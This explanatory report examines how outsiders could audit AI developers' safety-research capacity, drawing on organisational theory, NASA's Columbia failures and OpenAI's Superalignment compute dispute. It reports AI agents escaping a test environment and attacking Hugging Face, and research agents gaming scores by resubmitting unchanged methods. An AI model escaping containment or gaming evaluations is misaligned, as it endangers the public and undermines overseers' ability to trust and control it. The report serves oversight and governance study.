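# External auditing of AI developers' capacity for safety research

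## What would an audit of safety-research capacity examine?

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ researchers to find out how those systems could do harm and how to prevent it. In an audit of safety-research capacity, people from outside the company would examine whether those researchers can do serious work and whether anyone acts on what they find. The method comes from the reviews that universities and research institutes undergo. Outside audits are needed because the companies that know most about the risks of these systems also sell them.

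Investors, regulators and citizens can't inspect a company's safety team themselves to check whether it is as strong as the company says. They have only the company's research papers, its blog posts and the reports it publishes alongside new models. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser and then founded a nonprofit institute to promote independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. Fortune wrote that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the companies say about their own safety tests. Those tests at least produce published results, but there is usually no public record of a safety team's budget or of how much influence it has when a launch date is at stake.

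In August 2026 outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team, whose job was to assess whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the two sides agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff within existing teams now hold responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that its research leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety. The remaining disagreement is about whether this arrangement amounts to a team. Constantin worries that no single group now has an overall view of the risks. Arguably, though, specialists who sit beside the people building the models have more influence than a separate department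 would. The public record does not settle which view is right, and it contains no evidence that the old team existed only for appearances. Organisation charts and budgets from before and after July would help a good deal, as would frank conversations with the people who did the work.

### The terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It includes companies that train such models from scratch and companies that significantly extend what an existing model can do.

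Safety research aims to understand, detect or reduce the harm that AI systems could do, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. A safety team is a group that a developer employs mainly to do this research. The team's safety-research capacity consists of the people, computing power, access, freedom and influence that let it do sound safety research and have the results used. Access means being able to use unreleased models and training data and to consult the engineers who made them. Freedom means that researchers can study questions and report findings that the developer may not welcome.

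As an example of capacity, suppose six researchers suspect that a new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. They get access to the unreleased model that week and have enough computing power to test this properly. A colleague outside the group tries to disprove the result and can't, and the company postpones the launch while engineers deal with the problem.

A ceremonial safety team is one whose existence reassures outsiders but which lacks the means or the influence to change what the company does. Imagine forty researchers under a famous director. They publish every year and speak at conferences. But they receive each model after the company has fixed its release date, they queue behind the product teams for computing power, and their memos go to nobody with the authority to delay anything. Every one of the forty may be able and sincere. Headcount would rank this team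 far above the group of six, which is one reason to distrust headcount. (Real teams will mostly fall somewhere between the two, and the same team may have influence over one product and none over another.)

### Four things an outsider can check

When someone says that outsiders have "checked" an AI company's safety, the claim could concern any of four questions:

1. How does a particular model behave?
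2. Does the company comply with its own safety policy?
3. Do the organisation's practices, taken as a whole, keep its risks under control?
4. Can its researchers do good safety work, and does the company use it?

Most outside work so far has addressed the behaviour of models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, done to confirm or add evidence to safety claims. A typical example is the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) tested the final version and a "railfree" version through a programming interface. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and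 legal staff had to approve the published account. The evaluation is useful evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol but weak evidence about OpenAI's researchers, since a model may behave well because of excellent in-house work, methods copied from another laboratory's papers, or luck.

An audit could also examine whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. Many developers have one, a written policy on how they will manage the risks of their most capable systems. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess this compliance. They expect such reviews to increase compliance and to give assurance to people inside and outside the company. But because the company wrote the policy, complying with it may not require much. Brundage and colleagues see the same limit in any audit that only verifies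 claims, because a claim can be too weak to be worth confirming, for example that a company "thought about safety" before a release. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well.

An audit of safety-research capacity would focus on the safety team and assess what it can do. An audit of the whole organisation covers all of its systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and may well include the safety team as one part among many.

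An audit would examine research capacity separately from tests and policies because those mostly deal with dangers that somebody has already thought of. Evaluators probe for known kinds of bad behaviour, and safety frameworks list known kinds of risk. When a system does something nobody had planned for, the company depends on people who can notice it, work out the cause and get a fix adopted. A company with a spotless record on tests and policies might have very few such people, or might ignore the ones it has.

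### Passing one check and failing another

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a public report card dated July, ranked OpenAI above every other company in risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and varied work with external testers. That month, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

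These two facts are compatible, because the grade rewarded the breadth of OpenAI's testing relative to its competitors, while the admission concerns what the company did with its researchers' judgment. If anything, the admission suggests that the researchers were capable, since they knew what mattered and the company's practice fell short of it. In the terms above, OpenAI had the people, but they lacked influence, at least on this point. One admission isn't enough to establish whether this was a pattern or why it happened. Managers may have overruled the researchers, or the monitoring may have been planned but not yet built. An auditor would need the internal records to distinguish between these explanations.

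California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack.

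Two details in the coverage bear on research capacity more directly than the legal dispute does. After the attack, OpenAI said that it was "investing significantly more" resources so that it could intervene faster when its systems misbehave. Someone with access to the accounts could check what the increase is measured against, which people the money is for, and who decides how they spend it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own published research report, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state uses the finding against the company. An auditor of research capacity would count it in the company's favour, because a team that can publish such a result has some freedom, but only slightly, because outsiders never see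 the results that a company keeps back.

A developer can also fail on compliance while passing on nearly every part of capacity. It might employ excellent researchers and give them everything they ask for, then skip a review that its own policy requires because a competitor is about to launch. Its capacity would fall short only when decision-makers should have listened to those researchers and didn't.

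Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for when an auditor assesses the examined part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Their examples include a company that controls its flagship product well but not an internal tool with broader permissions, and one that defends its public interface carefully but leaves the storage of its models exposed. They warn that auditors easily drift towards whatever is most legible. For a research team, that is its best paper. A reviewer who reads that paper and concludes that the company does strong safety research has made the same error.

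### What the audit would look like

Universities and research institutes already have a procedure for evaluating research capacity, and its main parts also apply to AI developers. The organisation first writes a self-assessment report, a structured account of its work with evidence attached. A review panel of outside experts in the field reads the report, then makes a site visit to interview staff and check the report against records. After the visit, the panel writes its judgment.

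To audit a safety team, the panel would mostly compare different kinds of evidence. If the self-assessment includes a figure for the team's share of the company's computing power, the panel can check it against the allocation records. If the director describes a right to delay launches, the panel can ask when the team last used it, then ask a junior researcher and a product manager the same question.

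The closest existing design in the AI field is frontier AI auditing, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. They define it as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want such audits to happen, and several of them work at organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR. Their argument that audits are needed therefore deserves some scepticism, but their list of what an auditor would have to see is still valuable.

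They treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis, and ask lead auditors to combine three lenses: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Their lists already include much of the evidence that a capacity review needs. Auditors should receive non-public information about compute allocation, and the hardware lens includes how a company divides its computing power between development and deployment. Governance records include board minutes, release checklists, decision logs and message threads where staff escalate concerns. Auditors interview staff across safety, security, policy and product to compare how people make decisions with the process set out in policy. The appendix also lists casual conversations with employees and attendance at meetings. An auditor's access to this evidence would depend on the level of assurance, which is the stated degree of confidence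 that the audit aims for.

The purpose differs, however. Brundage and colleagues want computing records mainly so that auditors can confirm that a company used its computing power as it said, and detect large training runs that it has not disclosed. An auditor of research capacity would use the same records to see how much computing power the safety team requested, how much it received, and how long it waited. Brundage and colleagues want governance records to judge how far to trust the company's other statements and to find gaps in its control of risk, whereas a capacity review would use them to check whether individual research findings led to any change. Brundage and colleagues do recognise the problem that makes a capacity review worthwhile, describing internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. But their audits cover four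 categories of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour of AI systems, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI), and consider the quality of a company's research only as far as it affects those risks.

Auditors also lack a standard for adequate safety research. They can verify a specific promise about research, such as one to give the safety team a tenth of all computing power. But to evaluate a team against a standard, they need a written description of adequate safety research, and the laws, company policies and industry practices that Brundage and colleagues offer as yardsticks mostly concern risk management. A panel of peers partly avoids this problem by using its own judgment of what counts as good work. The panel then has to defend that judgment, especially in a field where experts disagree about which research is worth doing at all.

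No published audit whose stated subject is safety-research capacity has come to light. A private one may exist, since outside assessors generally work under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader kind of audit, which they call frontier AI auditing. They wrote that, as of December 2025, it did not yet exist, and that existing assessments focused comparatively little on how companies govern risk or on their safety culture.

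The newest arrangement is closer to an audit of safety-research capacity than earlier ones, but it is not one. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which comes closest to judging safety research because those evaluations are a product of it. The evaluators may talk to the researchers responsible for the work, but NPR's *OpenAI announces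 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. In ITPro's account, none of the four is assigned to examine whether OpenAI's safety researchers have the computing power they need, or what happens to their findings when a launch is due.

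## How can a safety team exist and still have little effect?

A ceremonial safety team can be useful to a company even if it changes nothing. In 1977 the Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how many kinds of organisations end up with departments like this, and included safety departments among their examples.

### How structure and work come apart

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) examines why organisations have formal structures, meaning a chart of departments and positions and the goals and policies that link them. Researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and never carried out their own decisions. There had to be some reason for the structures other than the one most theorists of the time assumed, which was that they coordinate work well.

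Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion create fixed ideas about what a responsible organisation looks like, which people come to take for granted. Once people expect a safety department, a company without one looks negligent. So companies set up safety departments and gain legitimacy, which brings them support and resources and makes them more likely to survive. They can get these benefits even if the department doesn't make anyone safer. Meyer and Rowan note that accountants assign a value to safety departments whether or not these measurably contribute to what the company produces.

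The new structure then interferes with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and following them takes time and money. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is federal safety inspectors who hold up business intolerably. A company could refuse the structure or admit that it doesn't fit the work, but either would reduce its legitimacy. It could promise to reform the structure, but that would concede the present one is inadequate. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations usually keep the structure and let daily work proceed independently of it, which they call decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't inspect it closely. They state goals vaguely and stop collecting figures on results, as with hospitals that "treat, not cure, patients".

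Close inspection would expose the gap, so the organisation keeps inspection to a minimum or turns it into a formality. People assume that their colleagues are competent and act in good faith. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies mostly go along with this, accepting credentials and vague goals at face value because that is more comfortable than checking. This is a problem for anyone designing an audit of safety research, because a company with such a gap will prefer an audit that doesn't look for it, and the auditor may be willing to provide one.

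Research is especially prone to decoupling. Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools and government offices as organizations whose methods are uncertain and whose results are hard to appraise. A safety team's output is much harder to inspect than a car, because it consists partly of accidents that never happen.

Meyer and Rowan's article presents a theory with illustrations. It suggests studies that others might run, but doesn't estimate how common decoupling is. Despite their talk of "myth and ceremony", Meyer and Rowan think the confidence that people display in decoupled organisations is in no way fraudulent, and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled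 policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without being planned. Finding such a gap at an AI company therefore does not by itself show that the company lied.

### Unused policies and useless practices

Meyer and Rowan were mainly concerned with policies that organisations adopt but don't carry out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, added a second kind of decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the practice does little for its stated purpose. They observe that organisations face growing pressure to make their practices match their policies. This pressure gets policies carried out, but the resulting practices can still do little for their purpose.

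Suppose a developer announces that its safety team may examine every new model for a month before launch. If the team gets only three days, an auditor can use access logs and release dates to show that the company isn't following its policy. But the team could get the full month every time and spend it on tests that current models pass easily and that reveal nothing about how they behave when they work unsupervised for days. A compliance review would pass this team, even though its tests are nearly useless. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know enough about the research to say that the tests are the wrong ones, and be willing to defend that opinion against the people who designed them.

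The two gaps also need different remedies. More time with the models would help the first team a great deal but would hardly help the second.

### NASA's safety organisation before the Columbia accident

NASA had several layers of safety offices when it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) devotes a chapter to the organisational causes. The Board was investigating an accident and the offices meant to prevent it, not research capacity, but much of its evidence concerns resources and influence, which a research team also needs.

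In its first briefings, NASA told the Board that its culture allowed any employee to stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board concluded that this did not reflect reality. The safety staff got most of their funding from the Space Shuttle Program, whose work they were supposed to check. Programmes bought safety services from NASA's centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. The Shuttle Program's manager, who was responsible for overall shuttle safety, had only one person on his safety staff. At the Johnson Space Center, a single official represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process, and before each launch he was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

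Congress had made NASA create separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but their money still came from the programmes. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the Rogers Commission called for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and independence from the programmes. NASA created the office that July, but its head never got that authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes for funds. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NASA still had no "independent and effective safety organization". NASA had changed its organisation chart, which outsiders could see, but left the flow of money much as it was, which is roughly what one would expect from Meyer and Rowan's argument.

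Outside reviewers didn't always catch the problem, either. In 1996 an advisory panel reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle work to a private company, and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the wish to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the shuttle to judge the damage, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the danger without the images that might have shown it. Safety staff were on the team assessing the debris, in the mission's evaluation room and on its management team, but they were largely silent in all three. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed their silence to a lack of capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program.

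Some engineers outside the safety offices were alarmed, and said so in emails that never reached the mission's managers. So a lack of influence wasn't peculiar to the safety staff. A richer and more independent safety office might still have faced managers who had decided early on that the foam was a maintenance issue. (The Board also had the advantage of hindsight, as it acknowledged.)

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and only it could waive a technical standard. The Board modelled this on the Navy's submarine programmes and on the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies launches for the US Air Force. The Air Force launches had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The two groups probably differed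 in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap was due to independent checking. The Board expected people inside NASA to resist its recommendations.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and people have argued about that pledge ever since. Leike wrote at the time that the 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

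The pledge was narrower than many readers assumed. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that amount stayed the same however much the company bought later. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would be 2 percent of the total. The company also had until July 2027 to provide the computing power, which it promised for work on superintelligence alignment without reserving it for one team. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Still, the announcement opened by mentioning the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, so it is understandable that the team's members thought most of the computing power was for them.

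The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team. All of them said the team never received close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control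 a stronger one, but one source said the team had to give up on more ambitious ideas.

Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever lost his seat. In their view, the team had lost the only member with enough standing in the company to argue for its share of computing power. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of computing power since it started in July. An auditor would want to know which is right, because trouble that began in November would mean the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues, while trouble that began in July could mean OpenAI never planned to provide the computing power on the schedule the team expected.

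Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known of this provision and OpenAI had never enforced it. Such agreements distort the evidence in a direction that is hard to judge, because discontented former employees had good reason to keep quiet, while contented ones have little reason to speak to reporters. OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, carried a similar account from one member of the team, who may well be one of Kahn's six sources.

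OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn before his article appeared. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They described putting more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. In Bromley and Powell's terms, they were disputing the means. If careful testing of present models protects people better than research on future ones, then giving the Superalignment team fewer resources could be a sensible research decision, though a company that changes its mind about a public pledge ought to say so.

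In the summer of 2024, five senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they asked what OpenAI was doing to provide the 20 percent of computing power it had promised to safety research and, if it wasn't providing it, what share that research received. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent to "safety-related research over multiple years". He added that the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company.

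Kwon is partly supported by the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models safe. Kwon's phrase "safety-related research" could include those existing efforts, so under his wording OpenAI could meet the target partly with work it was already doing.

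Both accounts could be accurate. The former employees describe what one team received in ten months, while Kwon describes what all safety work will have received over several years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned online summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the actual allocation at between 1 and 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. This evidence is second-hand, and it isn't clear what total the percentages refer to. Even if the figure is right, it fits the second reading. The pledge is therefore of little use to an auditor or the team, because OpenAI could give the team very little for three years without breaking it.

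In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, as Miles Brundage announced when he left. In February 2026 it disbanded a small Mission Alignment team and gave its members other jobs. The disputed end of the Preparedness team came that July. Of the four teams, only Superalignment was mainly a research team in the sense used here, so the four cases are not equivalent. Still, frequent reorganisation may itself do harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's repeated reorganisations in pursuit of efficiency had reduced the safety budget and sent employees conflicting messages.

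### Did the capacity disappear or move?

When a company dissolves a safety team, it may be giving up the work or only moving the people who do it. Similarly, a new team may consist largely of people who already did safety work at the company. According to AIwire, most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined Superalignment in 2023, so the launch added fewer researchers than the announcement might suggest.

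After ending Superalignment, OpenAI seems to have reassigned the team's staff, then lost some of its safety researchers, and perhaps rebuilt some capacity with new people. Kahn reported that OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including the cofounder John Schulman. Not all eight had worked on Superalignment, so subtracting them from the 25 would be wrong. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a rival developer, so OpenAI lost their skills but the field did not. OpenAI has continued to publish safety research, including the 2026 finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

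An auditor with internal records could learn much more, including where each of the 25 named people was a year later and how much of their time still went to the same problems. Some of the team's projects presumably continued under other managers, and computing records would show whether those projects had more or less compute than before. The auditor should also ask who took over Sutskever's role in arguing for resources. If most of the researchers stayed, kept their projects and could now get their experiments run, then dissolving the team increased capacity. If they stayed but spent their time preparing products for launch, OpenAI lost their research. The auditor should interview both people who stayed and people who left, since the two groups have different reasons to slant their accounts.

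Other companies have made similar changes. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team. The team had about thirty members at its largest, but Microsoft had cut it to about seven the previous October and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. That November The Information reported that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team and moving most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products. Both teams dealt more with fairness and the ethics of products than with the safety research discussed here. Microsoft's layoffs were a clear loss of staff, but the effect of Meta's move is harder to judge. The announcement doesn't show whether the members gained influence by working closer to the products or had less time for their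 earlier work because of product work.

The Columbia investigation documented the outcome of one such move. Boeing, a shuttle contractor, had been transferring its analysis of debris damage from California to Houston. In October 2002 the Shuttle Program predicted that this would increase risk, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate, and it drew up a transition plan. The Board found that Boeing and NASA had not fully carried out the plan and that the replacements' training was uneven. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. The piece of foam that hit the shuttle was about 400 times larger than the objects their computer model was designed for, and nobody consulted the people who might have warned them.

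## What makes up research capacity, and how can it be measured?

Headcounts are easy to obtain, but a reviewer would learn more about a safety team by examining six components of research capacity: people, computing power, access to models and data, freedom, influence on decisions, and the quality and use of results. Boeing, for example, still had a debris-analysis group after the move to Houston, but counting its engineers would not have shown how much experience the group had lost. Each component needs a measure and a record to check it against, and the reviewer should know the easiest way to fake the measure.

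### Questions from prosecutors and laboratory reviewers

When US prosecutors investigate a company, they have to decide whether it seriously tried to prevent the offence. Its compliance programme, the staff and rules meant to keep employees within the law, may exist only on paper. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) therefore has prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice.

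Many of the U.S. Department of Justice's questions about compliance staff would suit a safety team almost unchanged. The department asks how compliance staff compare with other departments in pay, rank and access to decision-makers, and whether senior managers sit in when compliance staff meet the board. It also asks whether the company has refused their requests for resources, and why, and whether it has ever stopped or modified a deal because of their concerns. The department warns that its questions form "neither a checklist nor a formula". Under its enforcement policy of March 2026, it still expects companies to have effective, risk-based programmes, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

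The prosecutors' questions are good at exposing a team without resources or influence, but they can't establish whether its research is any good.

A reviewer can use the National Research Council's *Best Practices in Assessment of Research and Development Organizations* (2012), which recommends assessing management, technical quality and impact, and describes review by outside experts as essential. The council, part of the US National Academies, wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory that wanted to know how to assess research organisations.

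Part of this guidance fits safety teams badly. The National Research Council says a laboratory's work should match its parent organisation's mission and its customers' needs. A safety team's parent is the AI developer, and its nearest customers are the people preparing the next launch. A team that helped every launch go out on time would satisfy them, even if it never found anything wrong. A review panel would therefore have to count the people the systems could harm among the team's customers.

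### People

Headcount is a weaker measure of research capacity than the number of experienced researchers who spend most of their time on safety research, along with how many of them left in the past year. A company that lists 60 safety staff who spend an average of 30 percent of their time on such research has the equivalent of 18 full-time researchers. Auditors could get these figures from payroll records, project assignments and exit dates, and use interviews to check whether staff actually work on their assigned projects.

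The easiest way to inflate the figure is to relabel people. A company can move its content-policy staff into a "safety" division the month before a review without hiring anyone or changing anyone's work. Comparing job descriptions from before and after the move would usually expose this.

According to the National Research Council, many organisations have found that workforce quality is the most reliable predictor of future research performance. Quality is harder to measure than headcount, and the share of employees with doctorates is a poor substitute. The council wants experts to read the researchers' papers and talk informally with the researchers where they work. Prosecutors would also compare pay and rank. A developer will probably lose its best safety researchers if they can only get promoted by moving to product work.

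### Automated researchers and headcount

A study from Anthropic in August 2026 made headcount an even weaker measure of research capacity. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards).

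For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey written by other agents. Each then proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the result for the others to build on. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) but not the test questions. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

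Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.55 would have closed 25 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 1 (0.15 ÷ 0.60). The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one.

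For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the failures but fell short of eliminating them. In comparison runs on sycophancy, agents with access to the shared forum closed 23.3 percent of the gap, and agents with the literature survey closed 29.4 percent.

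The human comparison involved 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chip, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

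The result does not show that agents are now better safety researchers than people. The humans could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, and most of research consists of doing so. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues make both points and decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading companies might have done better than their 28 volunteers.

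The agents also needed people to define each failure and build tests for it first. A lot of safety research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, argues that much of this work is "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then be confident in a solution that doesn't work, even if no agent had tried to sabotage anything. Some of Anthropic's agents did try to cheat, and the monitoring system caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was also an AI model, so the true number could be higher.

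For well-defined problems, five people with many agents may get more done than forty people without them. A reviewer still needs to know about the people, especially whether there are enough of them to choose the problems, build the tests and check what the agents produce. The reviewer could sample agent-produced results and ask who checked each one and how often that person has rejected a result. Rejections are better evidence of real checking than approvals, because a company could easily have somebody approve everything.

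### Computing power

Computing power limits how many experiments a team can run and how large they can be. It matters more as agents take over some of the work, because they run on the same scarce chips. The obvious measure is the safety share of compute:

safety share = computing power used for safety research ÷ computing power used for all research

The result depends heavily on what the company counts. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing power for research in a year. Its safety researchers use 30. Another 150 go to dual-purpose training, which teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. A single training run for the flagship model takes 600, and other research takes the remaining 220. Outside the research budget, the developer uses another 50 units for filters that screen customers' requests in its products.

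| What the company counts | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Safety research and product filters | 80 ÷ 1,050 | 7.6% |
| Safety research, product filters and dual-purpose training | 230 ÷ 1,050 | 21.9% |
| Safety research only, with the flagship run left out of the total | 30 ÷ 400 | 7.5% |

The safety researchers have 30 units in every row. Filters protect the public and may deserve plenty of computing power, but running them doesn't produce new knowledge about how models fail. Dual-purpose training is harder to classify. Some of the most valuable safety work changes how a company trains its main models, and a strict definition would exclude it. One test is whether the company would have run the job anyway for commercial reasons. Since people will disagree about the answer, it is better to publish the narrow figure and the dual-purpose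 figure separately than to argue over a single percentage. The dispute over OpenAI's 20 percent pledge might have been shorter if the company had published both figures in 2023.

The auditor should define what counts as safety research. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own metrics instead of only confirming figures the company calculated by its own methods. The auditor should check the log of the software that assigns jobs to chips, which typically shows who ran each job, when and on what hardware. Companies can also label each job by project, and the easiest way to inflate the share of computing used for safety research is to put a safety label on ordinary work. To check for this, an auditor could read the code for a few dozen randomly chosen jobs with that label. The log should cover the whole year, because a company could give safety research more computing just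 for the month before the audit.

Even an honest share leaves things out. A team with 3 percent of the chips may get only the oldest ones, or lose them whenever a product team is in a hurry. A reviewer should therefore also compare what the team asked for with what it got. If the 30 units were all that it received after asking for 300, the company met a tenth of its requests. (A team that has learned not to ask will have an excellent approval rate, so interviews are needed here as well.)

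### Access to models and training data

Auditors can measure safety researchers' access to a new model by counting the days between when the company's own staff started using it and when the safety researchers could start experimenting on it. Permission logs record both dates. If product engineers had the model in March and the safety team in June, the safety team had three months less to find problems. Prosecutors similarly ask whether anything limits or delays compliance staff's access to relevant data, and what the company is doing about it.

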